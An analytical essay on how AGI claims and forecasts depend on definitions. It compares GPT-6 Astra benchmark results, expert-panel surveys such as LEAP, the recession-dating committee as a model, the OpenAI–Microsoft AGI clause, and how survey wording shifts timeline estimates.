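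It was Huang's second such announcement of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that in March he pointed to the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw and suggested that an AI could run a billion-dollar company, though not Nvidia. On an earnings call in late August, he called the milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. AGI can't have arrived in both March and September unless the meaning of the word changed in between. Huang also has an obvious interest in the claim, since OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and 400,000 more were about to come online.

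Brockman was more careful about the date when he spoke to the analyst Ben Thompson before the launch, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026). He thought either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI, according to 卜 in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛*. He described AGI as a gradual process with no single moment of arrival, and said that in two years we might look back and find it had arrived without our noticing, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI承认：为了AGI安全，推迟最新模型，赚钱也得让路*. Speaking for himself, he added, "I do think we're there."

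Brockman's remark about looking back is a prediction that the narrative sentence "AGI was created in September 2026" will one day be true. That sentence may become the accepted account, as "the Thirty Years War began in 1618" did, but this depends on what later models do and on what people then mean by AGI. If Astra's successors are far more capable, historians may regard Astra as only an early step.

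Others date AGI quite differently. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions and has not arrived by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that "we got AGI when we started to have language", and in 2023 he and Peter Norvig published an essay announcing its arrival. For them, the important change was from programs that did one thing to programs that could be asked to do almost anything, even if they did it badly. On this view, the first large language models count as general although they were barely articulate, and a pocket calculator does not because its superhuman ability is narrow.

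Joscha Bach, who championed AGI when it was unfashionable, thinks today's models still don't qualify. A truly intelligent system, he says, would not have to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel, another AGI pioneer, has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas looks for breadth, Bach for efficient learning and Goertzel for originality, so their disagreement would remain even if they agreed completely about what Astra can do.

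### Astra against the old tests

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra with the tests that people had proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Huang nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

Proposed tests for general AI include the Turing test and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In Nils Nilsson's employment test, a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid to do, and in the Lovelace test, it has to create something its designers cannot explain. The AGI Society had no results from Astra itself for the Turing and Lovelace tests, so it relied on evidence about earlier GPT models. Astra's scores on newer benchmarks were uneven, with 97.6% on a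 set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using ordinary computer programs, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

GPT-6 Astra's most discussed result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two versions of the "harness", the software that passes information between the game and the model. With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. The other version, called the provider adapter, also carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one request to the next and compresses long histories to fit.

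The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them ranges from about 36 points with maximum reasoning to about 60 with medium reasoning.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

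Reducing the model's reasoning lowers its score by up to 24 points without the adapter, but hardly affects it with the adapter. The best score also cost more with the standard harness, about $26,000 compared with $19,000, because the model needed more steps to solve the games.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents 99.9% as the result and describes the benchmark as saturated. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% to the harness, and also reports that five metrics were revised after the launch. The title overstates the case, since the harness mainly lets Astra keep its earlier reasoning between moves, as human players do, and even 62.7% was a record. The higher score is probably the better guide to what someone using Astra can get out of it, while the lower one is better for comparing it with other companies' models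 under the same conditions. A forecasting question with a threshold of 90% would need to specify the harness, because that determines whether Astra passes.

Neither score establishes that GPT-6.2 Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on efficiency, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but these games are a very small sample of human skills. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra reached 100% with the adapter in December, but ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score as proof of AGI. A team called Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. The competition used its own conditions, so the scores are not directly comparable, but few people would consider a program built to win that contest a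 general intelligence.

The AGI Society also distinguished the system Huang and Brockman were talking about from the one that produced a result many people would count towards AGI. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The "unified system" clause on Metaculus exists to stop people from adding up results from different systems in this way.

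### Ten harder tasks

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, prefers a more demanding list. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI could do ten tasks by the end of 2027. They agreed that doing eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and knowing when to laugh, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel.

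Such a list is much harder to pass by training for the test, and requiring only eight of the ten tasks keeps one odd task from delaying the date, as *Montezuma's Revenge* does on Metaculus. But most of the tasks need a judge. Literary critics disagree about which books deserve a Pulitzer, and Nobel committees often wait decades before recognizing a discovery. If the judges of these tasks take as long, they will not know by the end of 2027 whether the last task has been done.

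On the day Astra launched, Marcus called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. One task is to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can verify. Astra's work on Navier–Stokes comes close, but a single proof, however hard, doesn't show that it can handle arbitrary ones. Whether an AI passes depends heavily on how people interpret words like "arbitrary" and "reliably". Agreeing on those words was probably easy in 2024, but it will be harder when money is due.

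Marcus also makes a more general objection in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that people who announce AGI confuse performance on individual tasks with intelligence as a whole and quietly redefine the term. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats 99.9% on one benchmark as proof of AGI. But it also limits what his own list can establish, since an AI could do all ten tasks and still fail at an eleventh. A list of tests can only provide evidence of generality, and people have to decide in advance how much evidence they will accept.

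Some forecasters predict AGI without defining it. The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the industry, did this when it predicted "AGI 2027." By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI had already arrived when the report made this prediction. By Metaculus's stricter definition, the forecast requires a robot to build a model Ferrari by the end of 2027. Readers at that point could disagree about whether the forecast was right even if they agreed about what had happened.

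### The case against a milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, of the AI as Normal Technology project, think better tests would not solve the problem. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that AI will not have sudden, large effects upon reaching any particular level of capability. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, whose importance was clear as soon as it exploded. Even if everyone agreed that an AI system was general, businesses would still have to build products around it, and workers, customers and regulators would have to adapt. Governments and companies would therefore learn very little about what to do next from an announcement that AGI had been achieved.

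The history of electric power supports them, because the opening of the first power stations was easy to date but was little help in predicting when factories would become more productive. Some forecasts support them too. The median forecast among 35 forecasters on Metaculus is for world economic growth of about 7.4% five years after AGI, which would be extraordinary by past standards but is far below the 20–30% in Cotra's definition of transformative AI. These forecasters treat passing the tests and transforming the economy as separate events.

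Critics can answer that one threshold might matter in itself. If AI became able to do AI research without human help, each generation of models could build the next, and progress could speed up without waiting for hospitals or law firms to change anything. Only the few companies that build AI would need to adopt the technology, and they adopt it faster than anyone. The date of that event would be well worth forecasting, but it would apply to only one ability, which an AI might reach long before it could pass a two-hour Turing test or assemble a car.

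Kapoor and Narayanan now take this possibility seriously, though they don't assume it ends in superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on those capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a list of tests will tend to date general AI too early, because the people who write such lists prefer tasks they know how to mark.

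## Letting a panel decide whether the milestone has passed

A panel of experts can disregard a technicality, such as an unfinished video game, that would hold up a fixed list of tests. The geologists' quarrel over the Anthropocene vote shows that a panel's decision can be contentious, but other panels routinely settle dates with little dispute. The best example is probably the committee of American economists that decides when recessions begin and end.

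### How America dates its recessions

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, published its first dates for American business cycles in 1929 and created its Business Cycle Dating Committee in 1978. The committee looks for peaks, the months when economic activity was highest before a significant decline, and troughs, the months when it was lowest before a sustained recovery. A recession runs from a peak to the next trough.

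NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a decline in economic activity that is deep, widespread and more than a few months long. An extreme result on one of these criteria can partly make up for a weak one on another. In 2020, for example, the economy shrank for only two months, but the drop was so large that NBER's committee still called it a recession. The committee looks mainly at six measures published each month, including employment, income and industrial production, and has no fixed rule for weighting them. It doesn't use the popular rule of two consecutive quarters of falling output, which would have missed the 2001 recession.

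The committee has no deadline either. It waits until the statistical agencies have made their usual revisions and its members no longer doubt that a turning point has happened.

| Peak | Announced | Trough | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1980 | June 1980 | July 1980 | July 1981 |
| July 1981 | January 1982 | November 1982 | July 1983 |
| July 1990 | April 1991 | March 1991 | December 1992 |
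| March 2001 | November 2001 | November 2001 | July 2003 |
| December 2007 | December 2008 | June 2009 | September 2010 |
| February 2020 | June 2020 | April 2020 | July 2021 |

The announcements came 4 to 21 months after the events, averaging about 7 months for peaks and 15 for troughs. Troughs probably take longer because a recovery can fail, and the committee then has to decide whether the new decline belongs to the old recession. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun. In July 1981 it announced that a recession had ended a year earlier, and it later dated the start of the next one to July 1981.

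"The economy peaked in December 2007" is one of Danto's narrative sentences, since a month is a peak only if a decline follows it. The committee deals with this by distinguishing the month of the peak, which is an onset date, from the day of the announcement, which is a recognition date.

The committee has not changed any date it has announced since 1978, although it would if it concluded that one was wrong. The US government publishes no rival chronology, and the Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* describes the committee as the generally recognised arbiter. Its members have advantages over anyone who has to judge an AI milestone, because they can compare each case with many earlier recessions and get better data if they wait. It probably also helps that few people stand to gain or lose much from the exact month.

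### A majority vote on AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a much larger panel that might one day have to decide whether AGI exists. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe this panel, known as LEAP, which answers a survey about AI roughly once a month. The first three surveys included 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also took part. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

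The eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute asked panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that AGI exists, and in which year they expected this if it happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

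- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

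The median year of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that no majority agrees this century that AGI has arrived. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance does not reach 50% until about 2057, so giving 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is as likely as not would be a misquotation. This calculation is rough because the person with the median probability need not be the person with the median year.

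A footnote to the same results defines the year differently, as the first in which an AI system on the market outperforms the best person at nearly all nonphysical work. This version replaces the 90th percentile with the best human, no longer requires success in every occupation, and omits both the cost limit and the panel. The main text therefore defines a recognition date, while the footnote defines a threshold date. The two could be years apart even if everybody used the same definition of AGI, because panelists would need time to examine a new system and change their minds.

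The main definition is surprisingly strict in places. An AI that beat nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants would fail to meet it if it fell short in a single obscure office job. A system that its developer kept for internal use would also fail, however capable it was. Panelists may well ignore such details when they vote, as people often do with formal definitions, so forecasters have to guess whether they will.

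### From windscreen wipers to the rise of humans

LEAP also asked how large AI's impact on society would be by the end of 2040, measured on the Technological Richter Scale. The forecaster Nate Silver devised the scale to rank inventions roughly as the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. The levels in LEAP's question run from 5, for something like a leading brand of windscreen wipers, to 10, for the rise of humans. Panelists divided 100% probability among the levels.

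| Level | Examples | Experts' average | Superforecasters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Credit cards, video recorders | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, "technology of the century" | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9, "technology of the millennium" | Agriculture, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10, "technology of the epoch" | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The experts therefore gave a 35% chance that by the end of 2040 AI would at least match the Industrial Revolution, which is close to Karnofsky's short definition of transformative AI. Their answers about AGI imply only about a 20% chance that a majority will agree by 2039 that it exists. The comparison mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that many panelists think AI could transform society before LEAP would call it AGI.

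Panelists had answered the same question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Most individual forecasts moved by less than one level.

Nobody will score these answers. When LEAP first asked the question, it stated in the rules that the question "will not be resolved as it is inherently subjective", and it offered prizes for thoughtful explanations instead. That was sensible, because most of AI's effects may still be to come in 2040, as most of steam power's were in 1800.

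### Forecasting the voters

Anyone who predicts a panel's verdict on AI is predicting how the panel will judge as well as how AI will progress. This had already caused trouble in LEAP's first survey, which described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel, and autonomous researchers reduce years of work to months or less. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for what happened.

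The average answer from experts was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. Murphy and colleagues first reported these figures as the chance of each scenario, but the experts were predicting each scenario's share of the panel's votes, which can differ from its probability. Suppose one panelist thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose it anyway. Her best answer is 24%, the average of 80% and 10% weighted by their probabilities. Another panelist is certain that progress will be moderate, so he gives rapid progress no chance. He also answers 24%, because he thinks that share of his colleagues will exaggerate the progress and choose "rapid".

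Yarrow Bouchard pointed out the problem in November 2025, in a post called *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. Bouchard compared it to mistaking a forecast that Joe Biden will win 55% of the vote for a 55% chance that he will win. The blogger titotal took up the argument, and on 2 December Bouchard noted that the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

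Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario described a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher. Because there was no slower scenario, panelists might assume this was the least they should expect. To show how much answers can depend on how a question is presented, Bouchard cited an earlier survey by the institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave odds and saw examples of other unlikely events.

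One of the report's authors replied that the extinction example was mainly about the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, and that panelists only had to pick the closest scenario, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The second point is logically correct, but it does not rule out the effect Bouchard was worried about.

The reply also mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard considered that scenario "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". If informed people could disagree that much in 2025 about what AI could already do, they may still disagree in 2030, and the vote will partly measure how they interpret the scenarios.

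The institute had a good reason for asking about votes. If it asked only whether progress would be rapid, nobody could say in 2030 who was right, so it could not reward accuracy. The author defended the method on these grounds but acknowledged that some colleagues found the scenario questions much less convincing than the rest of the survey. Asking panelists for both their own probability and their prediction of the vote would reveal more, but it would lengthen an already long question.

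When a majority vote decides the question, the date also depends on how large the majority must be. Suppose 20% of a panel believes in 2035 that AGI exists, and the share rises by five points a year. It reaches LEAP's 50% threshold in 2041 and the 60% that geologists require in 2043. If the share rose by only one point a year, it would reach those thresholds in 2065 and 2075, ten years apart. The date therefore depends heavily on the threshold when panel members change their minds slowly.

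### Asking Nick Bostrom

A panel can also have just one member. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions, debated them in teams and revised them. One question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers.

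| Chance that Bostrom affirms AGI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI specialists among the experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The numbers of people behind these medians were small: about 30 superforecasters, 12 to 15 experts, and only five specialists.

Leaving the decision to Bostrom avoids disputes over how to count votes, and he has thought about the subject for longer than almost anyone. But the forecasters had to predict his standards as well as the technology. He could become harder to impress as AI improved, or announce AGI early because he wanted governments to prepare. A forecast for 2100 also requires a rule about who replaces him, since he was born in 1973.

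After the tournament, the institute asked forecasters about a demanding kind of AGI, meaning AI that can cheaply and fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world just as deeply. The median superforecaster gave this a 13% chance by 2070, lower than the 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050. Different groups answered the two questions, and only the tournament rewarded accuracy, so the definition may not explain the whole gap. Still, superforecasters seem to have expected Bostrom to apply a lower standard, or at least a different one.

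Such forecasts are also hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' answers in LEAP's 2026 survey imply about a 40% chance that a majority of the panel will agree by 2047, roughly double the chance they had given of Bostrom agreeing by 2050. They had probably become more optimistic about the technology after ChatGPT and its successors, but they might also have thought a majority of LEAP would be easier to convince than Bostrom.

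### When billions of dollars depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once had an agreement under which large sums depended on whether AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces it to 2019, when Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is too vague to settle a dispute between two large companies.

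According to Willison, The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had privately agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. This financial test is easier to check than the charter's definition, but it has little to do with generality, because a company could earn that much from a narrow product or lose money on a very general system.

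The companies turned to a panel in October 2025. As Microsoft (2025) announced, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then verify the claim. Several things depended on the verdict:

- OpenAI would go on sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
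- Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to selling access to its models through Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

OpenAI had an interest in declaring AGI early and Microsoft in denying it, so giving the decision to outsiders made sense. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so if OpenAI had built it and kept quiet, for instance to avoid alarming regulators, the panel would have had nothing to verify. Its verdict would have set the date on which a contractual right ended, which might have been long after the system first worked.

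The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and process had not changed, but on 27 April they replaced the agreement. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI will now share revenue through 2030, subject to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor a panel. Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) conclude that the AGI clause is gone, which seems right.

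Four months later, Greg Brockman called the launch of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era". Under the old agreement, people would have asked at once whether this counted as a declaration, and a panel might have had to decide with billions of dollars at stake. Under the new agreement, the remark had no financial effect on Microsoft. The two companies had strong reasons to define AGI carefully, and they tried a charter, a profit target and a panel before choosing calendar dates.

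### When a panel is the better judge

A fixed test is better than a panel when people care about a single checkable result. In LEAP's second survey, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. If an AI solved one with a proof that a computer could check, nobody would have to vote on whether the proof was correct. People might still disagree about what counts as substantial help.

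By late 2025, AI's benchmark results had outpaced most LEAP panelists' near-term expectations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But people who were wrong about when a system would arrive can still be good judges of what it can do once they have used it.

A panel makes more sense when the milestone has many signs, none of them decisive, as with a recession. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every office occupation, which no benchmark does. The drawback is that the panel may change before it has to decide.

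LEAP lost 23% of its experts between the first survey and the second, though only 4% between the second and the third. The institute planned to run it for three years, while the question about AGI covers the rest of the century. For the 2030 vote on scenarios, the institute promised that it would, if necessary, recruit a substitute panel of 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% industry experts and 35% policy specialists. Yet by Murphy and colleagues' own count, computer scientists were only 22% of the experts in the first three surveys and economists were 20%. This difference in mix may matter less than it appears to, because the professions made very similar forecasts.

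Weighting the responses could change the outcome of a close vote. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. About 8% worked at leading AI labs, compared with 18% of those invited. The institute adjusts its published averages for such differences and finds that the results hardly change. But if 51% of panelists said that AGI existed, even a small adjustment could remove the majority.

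LEAP's members also vote on the outcomes of questions for which they may win accuracy prizes, so they could vote to have their own forecasts judged correct. This is a small worry with hundreds of voters and modest prizes. It would be a serious problem if a panel of five were deciding who keeps a share of OpenAI's revenue, and such a panel should exclude anyone with a stake in the answer.

Reversals are harder to prevent. The recession committee avoids them by waiting, but a rule that counts the first majority would settle the question without a wait. Suppose 51% of LEAP agreed in 2041 that AGI existed, but only 47% agreed in 2042, after the newest system turned out to be unreliable at long projects. A forecaster who had predicted 2041 would be right under that rule but wrong under one that requires the majority to last. Requiring two majorities a year apart would filter out some false alarms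 but delay the result by a year.

That delay need not affect the date of AGI itself if the panel dates the event separately from the announcement, as the recession committee does. LEAP could ask every panelist who agrees that AGI exists to name the year it first existed, and publish the median. The answers might be far apart, since a panelist who shares Agüera y Arcas's view would date AGI to one of the first large language models, and another might date it to a system released that spring.

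## How much the choice of definition moves the forecast date

Two people who give different dates for AGI may disagree about the technology, or they may only mean different things by the term. Comparing forecasts from different groups that use different definitions can't separate these causes. Researchers can isolate the effect of the definition by randomly assigning different wordings to members of one group, because a large gap between the answers must then come from the wording.

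### Every task or every job

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that varied the definition among 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Most estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061 and of full automation of labor by 2138.

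Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues repeated the questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and again got a much later date for occupations than for tasks. The two ought to be nearly the same event, since an occupation consists largely of tasks. In 2022 the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. In 2023 they were 2047 for tasks, from 1,714 researchers, and 2116 for occupations, from 774.

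The question wording in 2022 and 2023 included the instruction "think feasibility, not adoption" for both groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, nevertheless interprets the later date as meaning that companies will take decades to adopt machines that can already do the work. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, but they would have misread the question.

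Careless answers probably explain some of the gap. AI research is an occupation, so full automation can't come before machines can do AI research. Yet in 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected full automation in about 104 years and the automation of AI research in about 109. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* pointed out that respondents overall expected AI research to be the last of four listed jobs to be automated, but expected full automation about forty years later, with no obvious job that would take that much longer.

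Even the format of the answers changed the forecast date. In 2023, half the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the chance that it would be reached by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For the same definition, machines doing every task, the median was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Switching from tasks to occupations had a larger effect, raising the median for both formats combined from 24 years to 93.

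The year 2116 is also uncertain because it depends on how analysts process the survey answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that analysts have to use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves. If someone gives a 20% chance for fifty years ahead, the fitted curve determines the year in which that person's chance reaches 50%. But the two wordings also differ at early dates, where the curve matters less: respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 for every task and by 2037 for every occupation.

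The order of the questions may matter more than any of this. People in the occupation group first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. The survey also told only the task group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If it mostly reflects what the questions brought to mind, then neither the task group's 2047 nor the occupation group's 2116 is a good summary of what AI researchers believed in 2023, and quoting only one of them is misleading.

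### When the threshold really changes

Changing the threshold itself can also move a forecast by decades. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 about the tasks that humans are paid to do. The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of them, and gave an even chance that it could do 90% within 25 years and 99% within 50. Respondents therefore expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take 25 years, as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%.

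Respondents don't always react to a looser definition, though. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports a 2019 survey about machines that can do "every or almost every" task people can do now. The date given for a 50% chance was 2060, only a year earlier than the 2061 that Grace's respondents had given for every task. If the last few tasks take as long as Gruetzemacher's respondents thought, the word "almost" should have made the date much earlier, so perhaps most respondents overlooked it.

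A lower quality standard can bring the forecast date close to the present. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI's output on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. They project that, if the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. They count work of "minimally sufficient quality" as a success, whereas Grace's definition requires machines to do the work both better and more cheaply than human workers.

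### Three milestones from one group

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all programming to superintelligence in a single year. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has published several updates to its forecasts in 2026, using three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
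- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The first two definitions don't require a list of tests, but they depend on a choice that no company is likely to face. A company that could use both engineers and AI would have no reason to give up either just to settle a forecast, so someone would have to judge which one it would have given up.

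According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), in April Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had concluded that AI's ability to complete long programming tasks was growing faster than they had thought. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median at November 2027, Lifland's at January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's at January 2029.

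In their November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

In April, Kokotajlo's forecast for an Automated Coder was mid-2028. In November, his forecast for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which is a harder milestone, was 2027. These dates are about a year apart, but they use different definitions. In August he had given only an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, so on that definition his forecast moved earlier by a year or more in less than three months.

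The main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on Anthropic, the company behind Claude. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes how METR spent eleven weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had put the chance of this by November at less than 4%.

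That evidence also depends on a choice of measure. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 as METR varied its assumptions about how difficult the test questions were. At 1.1, with the same 80% share, AI would have raised the pace by only 8%, and the case for moving the forecast would be much weaker.

### Why fast growth makes definitions matter less

The August update includes a simple model that shows why changing a threshold can have little effect on the date. It uses "uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

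For anything that grows exponentially at a steady rate, the effect of a new threshold is:

shift in date = doubling time × log₂(new threshold ÷ old threshold)

Suppose the definition of an Automated Coder required an uplift of 39 instead of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to reach 38 instead of 19, which is one more doubling and would move the date five months later. If uplift minus one doubled only every ten years, the same change would move the date ten years later.

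Kokotajlo made a real change of this sort in April, when he kept the written definition of an Automated Coder but changed the marker he used for it. The marker is based on AI's "time horizon", which METR measures as the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. He had thought an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his four-month doubling time, that change alone would bring the forecast date forward by about six months.

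How far the choice of definition moves the forecast date depends partly on how quickly a forecaster expects one milestone to follow another. Because AI might speed up AI research, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, expects a company with a Superhuman AI Researcher to have the other forms of superintelligence soon afterwards. Anyone who agrees will date the harder milestones close together. People who expect slow adoption or stubborn bottlenecks will put decades between them, as Metaculus forecasters do when they put transformative AI 19 years before a 30% jump in world output.

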